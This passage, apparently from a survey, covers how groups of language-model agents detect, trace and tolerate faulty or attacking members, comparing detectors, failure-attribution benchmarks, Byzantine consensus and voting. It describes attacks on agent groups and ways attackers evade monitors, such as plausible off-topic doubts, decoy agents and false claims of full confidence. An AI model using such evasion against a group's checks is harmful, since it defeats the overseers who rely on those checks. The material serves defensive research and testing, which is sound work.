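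Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard recognized attackers with over 75% accuracy in most tests with memory attacks, and over 80% when the agents had different roles. These figures don't show how often it flagged non-faulty agents. If the accuracy counts all agents and three of eight are faulty, a detector that never flags any agent would score 62.5%.

### BlindGuard: learning from normal runs

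A builder may have no labeled attacks to train on. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector only on discussions without attackers. For each agent, the detector combines the agent's own vector with the average of its neighbors' vectors and the average of the whole group's. The group average can help when a faulty agent's neighbors all agree with it.

To get examples of faulty agents, Miao and colleagues picked some agents at random and distorted their vectors. If *x* is an agent's vector, the distorted version is

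*x* + 0.8 × (length of *x*) × (a random direction of length 1).

With several hundred dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to *x*, so the distorted vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the original (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Training pulls the vectors of normal agents together and pushes the distorted ones away. After training, agents whose vectors are less similar to the others' get higher fault scores.

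Miao and colleagues compared this with G-Safeguard in groups of GPT-4o-mini agents, each with exactly three faulty agents. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows their results averaged over four arrangements. The last row covers a type of attack that G-Safeguard was not trained on.

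| Attack | AUC, G-Safeguard | AUC, BlindGuard | Agents misbehaving, no defense | With G-Safeguard | With BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, CSQA | 99.7% | 78.9% | 41.9% | 19.1% | 24.9% |
| False answers, MMLU | 98.9% | 85.2% | 37.6% | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| False answers, GSM8K | 98.7% | 68.7% | 11.9% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Tool attack | 99.6% | 86.3% | 44.1% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 95.1% | 74.7% | 24.8% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
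| Memory attack, CSQA, unfamiliar | 61.1% | 76.4% | 24.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% |

G-Safeguard was almost perfect on familiar attacks but not much better than guessing on the unfamiliar one. BlindGuard was worse on every familiar attack, but it didn't depend on having seen an attack before. BlindGuard is probably the better choice for a builder who expects unknown attacks, though its AUC in the seventies leaves many errors.

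In these tests, there were three attackers, and BlindGuard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. Each time it missed an attacker, it therefore flagged a sound agent instead. In a real group, the number of attackers is unknown. A version that flagged every agent above a fixed score did about as well in five of eight tests, but in the other three the share of agents misbehaving was 5 to 6 percentage points higher.

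False alarms did little harm to the final answers. In groups without attackers, accuracy on one set of common-sense questions was 90.0% without a defense and between 88.3% and 90.0% with BlindGuard. But agents can often answer such questions alone, so they lose little when the software cuts another agent's links. A false alarm would do more harm to the bridge briefing if the disconnected agent were the only one with access to the register.

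A false alarm can improve a defense's test score. In one case, BlindGuard flagged the non-faulty agent at the center of a star-shaped network. All messages pass through the center, so this stopped an attacker's wrong answer from spreading. That counted as a success in the test, although the agents could no longer share correct answers either.

Some of BlindGuard's performance does not depend on training. Comparing the raw text vectors gave an AUC of 71% to 75% on memory attacks, compared with 73% to 76% for the full method. The full method's advantage was larger in most of the tests with false answers. Running BlindGuard lengthened a three-round discussion from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes.

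### INFA-Guard: treating misled agents separately

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard sort agents into faulty and sound. An analyst that has accepted 1973 from the reader fits neither group well, because nobody set it up to deceive but it now spreads the same claim. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent infected, meaning that nobody controls it and its answer was right at first but later became wrong.

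They tested what happens if a defense deals only with the attackers. The defense began after the attackers had taken part for one round. When it left the infected agents alone, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when it treated both the attackers and the infected agents. Attack success also continued to rise between the first and third rounds, so the infected agents were misleading others. In the turnip stories, too, most of the harm remained after the liar had left.

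INFA-Guard's detector estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. Its input includes the agent's latest message, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds. An infected agent should show a shift from one answer to another, while an attacker argues for the false answer from the start.

The detector also uses the rule that an infected agent must have received the false claim from a neighbor. Suppose it marks the editor as infected, but none of the editor's neighbors looks suspicious. If the editor is also more than two links from any known attacker and its estimated probability of infection is not rising noticeably, the detector clears it. Otherwise, the detector marks the editor's most suspicious neighbor as the likely source.

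This rule assumes that false claims enter the group only through attackers. An editor agent that had read a web page containing an error could look infected, and the software might then wrongly blame a neighboring agent.

INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, with the same model, role, memory and tools as that agent. GPT-4o rewrites each infected agent's latest message to remove false or misleading content. The table shows how often a majority of agents gave the right answer or, for tool attacks, resisted the attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and were linked at random.

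| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, CSQA | 41.7% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| False answers, MMLU | 60.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| False answers, GSM8K | 81.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Tool attack | 33.3% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Memory attack | 63.3% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

Most of these percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per test, so the lead over G-Safeguard on MMLU would be two questions. The leads on tool and memory attacks are more convincing.

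GPT-4o's part in the repair also makes the comparison with G-Safeguard less fair. GPT-4o was instructed to give the correct answer when rewriting a message, so a stronger model was partly answering questions on behalf of a weaker one. The Inspector of Huang and colleagues, which also ran on GPT-4o in this comparison, reached 73.1% on CSQA without any graph detector. But it reached only 78.7% on memory attacks, so using a stronger model doesn't by itself explain INFA-Guard's result there. INFA-Guard's guard model read only 7% as many tokens as the agents did, compared with 227% for the Inspector.

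Zhou and colleagues do not report how many attackers the detector caught or how many sound agents it flagged. Both missed attackers and false alarms matter in a system that copies and rewrites agents. If the detector gave an attacker the lowest probability of being one, the software would copy that attacker into other positions.

### Choosing a response

After a detector flags the reader, the mildest response is to cut its outgoing links. The reader can still receive messages, so it might correct itself, and the software can restore the links if the alarm was false. Cutting all links also stops a hostile agent from seeing what the others write and adapting to it, but it prevents an honest agent from learning from them that it is wrong. Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard as cutting links in both directions, although their published algorithm removes only outgoing ones.

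Either way, the group loses the reader's work. In tests from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), groups completed 83% of their tasks when the defense isolated suspects and 97% when it repaired them. The paper's method, AcMAS, works on activations, the numbers inside a language model while it processes text. It averages the activations of agents in normal runs and flags any agent whose activations point in a clearly different direction. It then shifts that agent's activations back toward the average while the agent keeps working. This works only if the defender runs the model, so it wouldn't work for an agent that uses another company's model over the internet.

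Replacing the agent keeps its position filled, but the group may lose a source of information. INFA-Guard would replace it with a copy of another agent, such as the second reader. The group would then have two agents that rely on the newspaper and none that reads the register, so both votes for 1937 would come from one source. A new agent with the old reader's task and access to the register would be better, provided the register itself is reliable.

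If the software saves every agent's memory after each round, it can also return the group to the last round before the reader reported 1973. This removes the claim even from agents whose messages don't yet show its influence. But the group loses all the good work done since then, and the software has to identify when the claim entered. If the reader's document contains the misprint, the reader will report 1973 again after the restart.

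Responses aimed only at the reader don't change what the analyst has already accepted and may pass on to the writer. The system also has to correct the analyst's message and memory and then withdraw the conclusions that depend on the wrong year. INFA-Guard rewrites only the message, so an analyst that still remembers 1973 may repeat it in the next round.

A detector usually can't tell whether the reader lied or swapped two digits by mistake, so it seems best to start with a reversible step, such as cutting the reader's outgoing links for one round while a fact-checking agent checks the register. Replacing the reader or restoring an earlier state can wait for the result, unless the group is about to do something it can't undo.

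### Where the detectors fail

The drop in G-Safeguard's AUC from 95% to 61% shows how much a detector can depend on the attacks it was trained on. The attackers in these tests follow a few standard instructions, so the near-perfect results on familiar attacks may come from the detector learning to recognize the style those instructions produce. An honest reader that swaps two digits would not write in that style, so the detector could miss its error.

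*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on errors that agents made by themselves. Groups of agents solved escape-room puzzles in which each step built on earlier ones. Every step had a known correct result, so a program could label each action as right or wrong. The detectors, which included graph-based methods and language models acting as judges, depended heavily on labeled examples, did poorly on subtle errors and varied in quality with the model behind the agents. The origin of an error that later spread was among the hardest things to detect, although it is the most useful to find.

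BlindGuard can also miss false messages that look normal. Miao and colleagues give the example of a question about the probability that a student will have to hand in his homework. Attackers could escape detection by staying on the subject and adding plausible doubts, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. BlindGuard also flagged honest agents that made an extra assumption or set out their answer in an unusual format. The detector responds to unusual writing, which is only loosely connected to false content.

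They also gave attackers the correct answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while defending a false answer. This simple disguise didn't help much, as BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 76% and 84%, about the same as before. Stealthier attacks caused more trouble in the tests by Xu and colleagues, where graph-based detectors had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.94 for AcMAS. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most faulty agents and raises few false alarms.

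The graph-based detector's score fell to 0.38 when agents worked asynchronously, each starting as soon as its input was ready. Without common rounds, the graph no longer resembled those the detector had learned from. AcMAS, which judges each agent separately by its activations, still scored 0.93. But it would probably miss an honest agent that copies a misprint, since nothing unusual happens inside the model.

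Cooperating attackers can make each other look normal, as the reader and the misled analyst did in the five-agent example. Miao and colleagues tested a different tactic, in which one attacker wrote something irrelevant as a decoy for the detector while the other attackers stayed inconspicuous. In the chain, star and random arrangements, 31% to 36% of agents misbehaved without a defense, compared with about 20% with G-Safeguard and 17% to 19% with BlindGuard, so the decoy did little to defeat either detector. Attackers that endorse each other's arguments seem harder to handle. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, groups with G-Safeguard still got about half of the common-sense questions wrong.

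Tests can also overstate a detector's accuracy when the same tasks appear in training and testing, because the detector can learn what normal answers to those tasks look like. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), which concerns agents' use of tools, recommends keeping the two sets of tasks separate. It also compares graph networks with simpler models that receive no graph, to find out what drives detection. The attacks it studies mainly change the content of a tool call and leave its structure unchanged. A builder should make the same comparison on messages between agents before adopting a graph network.

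### Tracing a fault after a failed run

When the briefing turns out to be wrong, the builder wants to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. This task is called failure attribution. Unlike detection during a run, it starts from a known failure, and the builder has the complete log and more time. The result comes too late to protect this briefing but can prevent the next failure.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the group fail. In the briefing, that is the reader's message containing 1973, even though the harm to the city comes from the writer's advice. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies this step. Agent accuracy requires only the right agent. If the reader sent four messages, a method that picks the wrong one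 still gets credit for naming the reader.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent responsible for a failure. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, each labeled with the responsible agent, the step and the reason. According to *StepFinder* (2026), the test data consist of 126 failures from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones. In the original tests, accuracy at identifying the responsible step was only 25.5% on one of these parts and 8.8% on the other.

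Newer models do better. The table shows results from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) with Claude Opus 5, which did not have access to the correct answer. In the simpler method, the model goes through the log one step at a time.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built systems | Step, hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
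| Step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Adaptive influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

On the hand-built systems, the difference in step accuracy amounts to two of the 58 runs. An earlier method, CHIEF, identified the faulty agent more often there, in 72.4% of runs. Even with the best of these results, a builder would blame the wrong agent in more than a quarter of failures.

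Labeled mistakes that cluster at certain steps can inflate these scores. If the mistake were at step 2 in 40 of 100 runs, a program that always answered "step 2" would get 40% step accuracy. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only the gain over a baseline that uses position alone.

Larger benchmarks avoid some of the guesswork in labeling. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro inserts one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeps those that then fail, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses only the 1,750 multi-agent text runs because attribution in single-agent runs is already nearly perfect. Inserted errors can leave traces, so *BLADE* (2026) removes log data that would reveal where the error was inserted before running its tests.

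Some failures have more than one reasonable explanation. The reader swapped two digits, but the analyst could have opened the register, and the planner could have asked two agents for the date. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses expert labels that allow for several explanations. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a more lenient score that accepts a step close to the labeled one. A nearby step would be enough for a person who plans to read that part of the log anyway.

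Attribution also misses errors that did not cause a failure, though the same errors may cause one in a later task. In the escape-room tests, between 8% and 30% of the errors, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the group still solved.

Given these error rates, a builder should treat the named agent and step as a place to start looking. The builder can confirm the result by correcting the suspected message, rerunning the group from that point and checking whether it now succeeds. Several reruns are needed because agents don't always respond the same way to the same input. If the briefing still recommends waiting after the reader reports 1937, the fault lies elsewhere or has a second cause.

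## Building a group that tolerates undetected faults

Even good detectors miss some faulty agents, so a builder may want a group that still reaches the right result when one or two members are wrong and nobody knows which. Builders usually give several agents the same question and combine their answers. The number of agents needed depends on what a faulty agent can do.

### The Byzantine generals problem

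The hardest case is a Byzantine fault, in which a participant may do anything, including telling different peers different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, presented it as a story about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. One general sends an order to the others, and the method for passing it on must meet two conditions:

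- Agreement: all loyal receivers use the same order.
- Validity: if the sender is loyal, they use the order he sent.

With three participants, a single faulty one makes this impossible. Suppose the reader sends the bridge's opening year to the analyst and the writer, who then tell each other what they received. The analyst gets 1937 from the reader, but the writer reports receiving 1973. If the writer is faulty and made up 1973, validity requires the analyst to use 1937. But the reader could instead be faulty and have sent them different years. The analyst sees the same messages either way, so it has to use 1937 in both cases.

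If the reader is faulty, the writer is in the same position with the two values swapped. It received 1973 and hears 1937 from the analyst, so by the same reasoning it has to use 1973, and the two honest agents disagree.

A fourth participant solves this. The reader sends the year to the analyst, the writer and the editor. Each passes on what it received and then takes the majority of the three values it has. If only the writer is faulty, the analyst and the editor each have two copies of the reader's year against one false one. If the reader is faulty and sends 1937, 1973 and 1937, all three receivers end up with the same three values and choose 1937. (If it sends three different years, they all fall back on a default, such as "unconfirmed".)

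In general, tolerating *f* faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants. Lamport and colleagues prove this by having each of three participants simulate a third of a larger group. If six participants could tolerate two faults, three could tolerate one, which is impossible. The number of messages also rises quickly. With their method, passing on one value takes 9 messages with four participants and one fault, but 156 with seven participants and two faults.

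Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. If the reader sends a signed message saying 1937 to the analyst and another saying 1973 to the writer, the two can compare messages and see that the reader contradicted itself. When one builder runs the whole group, ordinary software can prevent the problem by delivering identical copies of every message to all agents. The 3*f* + 1 rule therefore matters most when agents have different owners and write to each other directly.

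The agents can still agree on something false. If an honest reader swaps two digits and sends 1973 to everyone, the protocol makes everyone use 1973 as the reader's report. If all four agents have read the same misprint, they agree on 1973 and meet both conditions. Lamport and colleagues say they don't try to define a bad plan. They suggest a majority vote and argue that a few traitors can sway it only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That argument is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but it doesn't apply to a bridge's opening year, which has only one correct answer even when the votes are almost evenly split.

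### How much a vote helps

Suppose five agents choose between 1937 and 1973. Each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942.

The group is therefore right 94.2% of the time. If one of the five always gives the wrong year, at least three of the other four have to be right, and the figure drops to 81.9%, barely better than one honest agent.

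Now suppose that no agent is hostile, but one question in ten misleads all five agents, perhaps because they share a document or a gap in their training. If each agent is still right 80% of the time overall, it must be right on 88.9% of the other questions. The majority gets 98.8% of those right and all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 89.0% of the time overall.

Adding agents helps only with independent errors. Eleven independent agents would be right almost 99% of the time, but if every agent gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, the group can't exceed 90% accuracy, however many agents it has.

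### How often models make the same mistake

Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

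Models from the same company shared more errors, but using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, because more accurate models shared more errors even across companies. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would then agree on correct answers that were marked wrong.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best model in the group. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer didn't always win the vote. The vote also gave the weakest models the same weight as the strongest, which probably explains part of why it did worse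 than the best model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula for correlated reports given earlier, three forecasts with the average correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites earlier research that puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but that research used different questions. Correlations between forecast errors also somewhat overstate how much the models share faults, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

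The choice of models can greatly affect how often agents in a group make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On questions that at least one model in the pair got wrong, one pair gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time and another only 2.1%. A builder should therefore test candidate models on questions like those the group will handle and choose accurate ones that rarely share a mistake.

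Using a model as a judge doesn't avoid shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. This weakens any method in which models score each other's answers.

### Medians and trimmed means

When agents return scores instead of answers, a single false score can distort the average. If four evaluators give a draft 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, and a faulty one gives it 0, the average falls from 8 to 6.4.

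| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 6.4 |
| Median (the middle score) | 8 |
| Trimmed mean (without the highest and lowest scores) | 7.67 |

A trimmed mean has to drop *f* scores from each end to protect against *f* false scores, so it needs at least 2*f* + 1 scores. If it drops fewer, false scores can remain and distort the mean. For example, if the evaluator that gave 7 also turns faulty and gives 0, dropping one score from each end leaves 0, 8 and 8, with a mean of 5.33, while the median is still 8.

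These methods suit scores better than facts. The average of 1937 and 1973 is 1955, a year that nobody reported.

The geometric median extends the idea to evaluators that each give several scores. If each evaluator rates a draft on accuracy and clarity, its two scores mark a point on a plane, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. With only one score per evaluator, it is the ordinary median. A distant point pulls on it no harder than a nearby one, so an evaluator can't gain influence by giving extreme scores.

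*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system called DecentLLMs. Worker agents answer a question separately. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, including factual errors, made-up facts and faulty logic. Software calculates the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and selects the answer with the highest result. No agent leads the group, so a faulty leader can't hold up the decision.

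DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 difficult exam questions. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's proposal, but they didn't run those votes. They assumed that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list, and that the group would accept it. The workers were small open models, while the evaluators included much stronger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. The evaluators might have done just as well answering the questions themselves, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

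Jo and Park also used one question to test how many faulty evaluators the system could tolerate. Eight honest evaluators worked alongside up to seven faulty ones, which gave a faulty worker's answer full marks and all other answers zero. The system chose a correct answer with six faulty evaluators, but with seven it chose the faulty worker's answer, even though most evaluators were honest. An honest majority limits how far faulty scores can move the geometric median, but they may still move it enough to change the ranking.

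The honest evaluators weren't very reliable either. With one faulty evaluator, a wrong answer scored 83.0 out of 100, ahead of two correct ones at 80.4 and 55.6. The faulty workers had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, so their answers were easy to recognize. A plausible claim that the bridge opened in 1973 would probably score much better. Reaching a decision took about 221 seconds, which is slow for a group with many claims to settle.

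### Can a group survive six faulty agents, or not even one?

Two studies reached seemingly opposite results on how well groups of language-model agents tolerate faults, but they used different tasks, kinds of faulty agents and measures of success. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups stayed accurate with six of seven agents malicious. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports that one Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse.

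| | Zheng and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer mathematics and safety questions | Agree on any one of the honest agents' starting numbers, between 0 and 50 |
| Faulty agents | Six of seven, built on a weaker model | One to four alongside eight honest agents, with instructions to prevent agreement |
| Success | The group's answer is right | All honest agents hold the same valid number |
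| Result | 70% to 90% right on mathematics, depending on the links between agents | Agreement collapses with one faulty agent |

In the first experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the "malicious" agents ran on a weaker model (GPT-3.5-turbo) than the normal agent (GPT-4o-mini), but all had the same instructions to be helpful, and none was told to mislead anyone. In fully linked groups of six malicious agents and one normal one, an average of 62.9% of the agents, or 4.4 of the seven, had the right answer to the mathematics questions before any discussion. Even if the normal agent was always right, the malicious ones must have been right about 57% of the time. Each subject had only ten questions, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one didn't. On the safety questions, accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%.

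Zheng and colleagues then built a method that weights agents by confidence. One version got every question right with six of seven agents faulty, a harder case because the faulty agents in these tests began with wrong answers. But the method estimates confidence with a classifier that reads the activations inside every agent's model, including those of the faulty agents. The classifier learned from labeled examples which activations go with right answers. Like AcMAS, the method works only if the builder runs all the models.

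In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, no answer is better than another, so the agents can't use knowledge to recognize a bad proposal. The run also fails unless all honest agents agree on the same number. If seven of eight honest agents settle on 20 and the eighth stays at 21, the run fails, although a majority vote would have chosen 20.

Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the model Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and larger groups did worse. Mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. When faulty agents were present, they mainly prevented a decision. Most failed runs hit the limit of 50 rounds, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number.

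Ordinary code could have prevented most of these failures. All agents in the game receive the same messages, so a program that took the median of the first round's numbers would give every honest agent the same result immediately. For decisions like this, the agents should supply the values and ordinary code should combine them.

Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a partial version of this in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. Before an agent saw the others' numbers, software removed the *f* lowest and *f* highest. The agent, running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, then proposed its next number as before. The table shows how often 15 honest agents agreed when all agents could read each other, with *f* set to the number of faulty agents. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

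| Faulty agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% |

A builder seldom knows the number of faulty agents, so Anand and Pappas also set *f* to 6 in groups with zero, two or four faulty agents. Groups with the filter always agreed, while those without it agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively. The filter helped even when no agents were faulty, which suggests that it also helps by narrowing the range of numbers agents choose from.

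The filter made little difference in another group that had fewer links but was still densely connected, where agents usually agreed without it. The faulty agents' numbers were easy to filter out in these tests because the agents pushed toward the ends of the range and had no information about the filter. A faulty agent that proposed numbers within the honest agents' range could get past it.

### Choosing neighbors without trusting their confidence

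Trimming works for numbers, but agents that exchange written answers need another way to decide which answers to drop. In one prompt-based version of Zheng and colleagues' method, each agent reports how confident it is, and the answer with the highest average confidence is chosen. A faulty agent can exploit this by always claiming complete confidence.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested that attack and proposed a method that ignores what senders claim about themselves. In Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC, each agent does the following:

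1. It answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It reads its neighbors' answers and scores them itself.
3. It drops up to *F* of the lowest-scoring neighbors, but only those that score below its own answer. *F* is the number of faulty neighbors the builder wants to tolerate.
4. It revises its answer using those that remain, then repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

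The table compares the two methods in fully linked groups of seven agents. The first four tests had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that claimed a confidence of 1.0. The last test had four strong agents and three attackers. The second column shows how often a strong agent was right before any discussion in the SAC runs, and the others show how often the group's majority was right at the end.

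| Test and strong model | One strong agent | Reported confidence | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| Commonsense170k, GPT-5 | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

Relying on reported confidence did severe damage even with strong models. SAC prevented nearly all of it, but the group was usually no better than one strong agent. In the last test, the four strong agents formed a majority and started with the right answer, so a plain vote before the discussion would have been right every time. Discussion with SAC lowered accuracy to 93.3%.

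SAC also needs many more model calls than a plain vote. With seven agents and six rounds, it makes 7 × (1 + 2 × 6), or 91 calls, compared with seven for the vote. It makes the most sense when a builder doesn't know which agents are strong, or when the agents can't send their answers to one trusted program that counts votes. An overconfident agent can still reject correct answers from its neighbors and stay wrong. The attackers in these tests replayed a weak model's answers, so the results don't show how SAC handles an attacker that writes to persuade.

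Agents also need enough links to be able to drop neighbors. In the bridge briefing's chain, the analyst hears about the source only from the reader, so if it drops the reader, it loses the evidence. Lee and colleagues therefore require a graph to be (*F* + 1)-robust. A graph is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents within it, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbors outside that group.

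A five-agent chain fails this test for even one fault. If it is split between the reader and the analyst, only one link joins the two parts, so no agent in either part has two neighbors in the other. If all five agents are linked to each other, the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbors outside it. This makes the graph 3-robust, which is enough for *F* = 2. Robustness keeps the agents connected after each drops up to *F* neighbors, but they still have to recognize which answers are wrong.

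### Treating wrong answers as crashes

Some builders use fewer agents by assuming a milder kind of fault. An agent that crashes sends nothing, so it can't mislead the others. Standard methods for keeping computers in agreement tolerate *f* crashes with 2*f* + 1 participants. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), from the company Lyzr, applies this number to wrong answers, on the grounds that models don't deliberately work against a vote.

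Patel and colleagues' system splits a job into small tasks, gives each task to several agents and groups similar answers together. It accepts the largest group's answer if that group contains at least 60% of the answers. Otherwise, it asks more agents, up to 13. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote among five agents is wrong 0.12% of the time, and a vote among 13 is wrong about once in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million tasks for the full system.

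The lower number of agents, 2*f* + 1, is sufficient here because one trusted program collects all the answers, so no agent can tell different peers different things. In a group of three, two correct agents can then outvote the third even if it is hostile. Treating wrong answers as crashes would not justify the lower number, because a crashed agent never votes for a wrong answer such as 1973.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between errors of models from different families, which is low compared with the measurements above. They also give an upper bound on the group's error rate when errors are correlated:

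(1 − ρ) × (error rate with independent errors) + ρ × *p*,

where ρ is the correlation and *p* is one agent's error rate. With their own values of 0.08 and 5%, and 13 agents, the bound is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The actual rate may be lower, but the bound doesn't support a promise of 3.4. The paper states that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet that target. Solving its formula for ρ instead gives a limit of about 0.00005 with 13 agents.

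Asking more agents when the vote is close doesn't help with shared errors either. If the first five agents all read the same misprinted page and answer 1973, the system accepts the year without asking anyone else.

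## Keeping correct dissent from being silenced

Suppose eight agents report when a bridge opened. Six read the same misprinted web page and say 1973, while two checked the city register and say 1937. A majority vote gives the wrong year. A detector that looks for unusual agents may do more harm than the vote by cutting off the two that are right.

### Why a correct dissenter looks faulty

Many defenses, including graph detectors, measure how far an agent is from the rest of its group. One such rule might flag any agent more than 1.5 standard deviations from the group's average. If 1937 counts as 1 and 1973 as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two agents that read the register are each 0.75 from the average, or 1.73 standard deviations, so the rule flags both.

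If six agents had read the register and two had read the misprint, the two wrong agents would also be 1.73 standard deviations from the mean. The calculation doesn't use the true year, so it gives the same result in both cases. *BE-CTDE* (2026), which applies a similar cutoff to agents in reinforcement learning, notes that deviation measures inconsistency, not malicious intent, because honest agents deviate too. Trust scores that reward agreement with the majority have the same weakness, and a dissenter's low score then perpetuates itself.

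Even an accurate detector will mostly isolate sound agents if faults are rare. Suppose a group of eight contains one faulty agent in 10% of runs and none in the others, and the detector isolates 95% of faulty agents and 5% of sound ones. In 1,000 runs, it isolates 95 of the 100 faulty agents and 395 of the 7,900 sound ones, so only 19% of the 490 isolated agents are faulty.

If the false alarms are independent, about a third of runs lose at least one sound agent. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.2%. Even the assumed 5% is optimistic, since SentinelNet had a higher rate in its tests.

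A second check with the same error rates would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first check's. It would also flag about 90 of the faulty agents and 20 of the sound ones, so 82% of the isolated agents would be faulty. But another detector that measures distance from the group would probably flag the same dissenters. Looking up their claims in the register is much closer to an independent check.

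### Minority Sentinel: deciding when to overturn a vote

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an outvoted agent is right. Three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 benchmark questions separately, then debated each one for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions. Choosing the right side of every split would have raised that to 84.3%.

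Unanimous votes were apparently no more reliable than two-to-one majorities. The published totals imply that both were right about 74% of the time, if the majority was right in all the other splits, as the paper's scoring assumes.

Minority Sentinel is a classifier that decides when to reverse a split vote. It combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that the minority is right, and it reverses the vote if that probability exceeds a threshold. It uses 22 features of the debate:

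- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether each side brought new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different answers before the debate.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which rates each side's reasoning without knowing the correct answer and counts agents that switched without giving a real reason.

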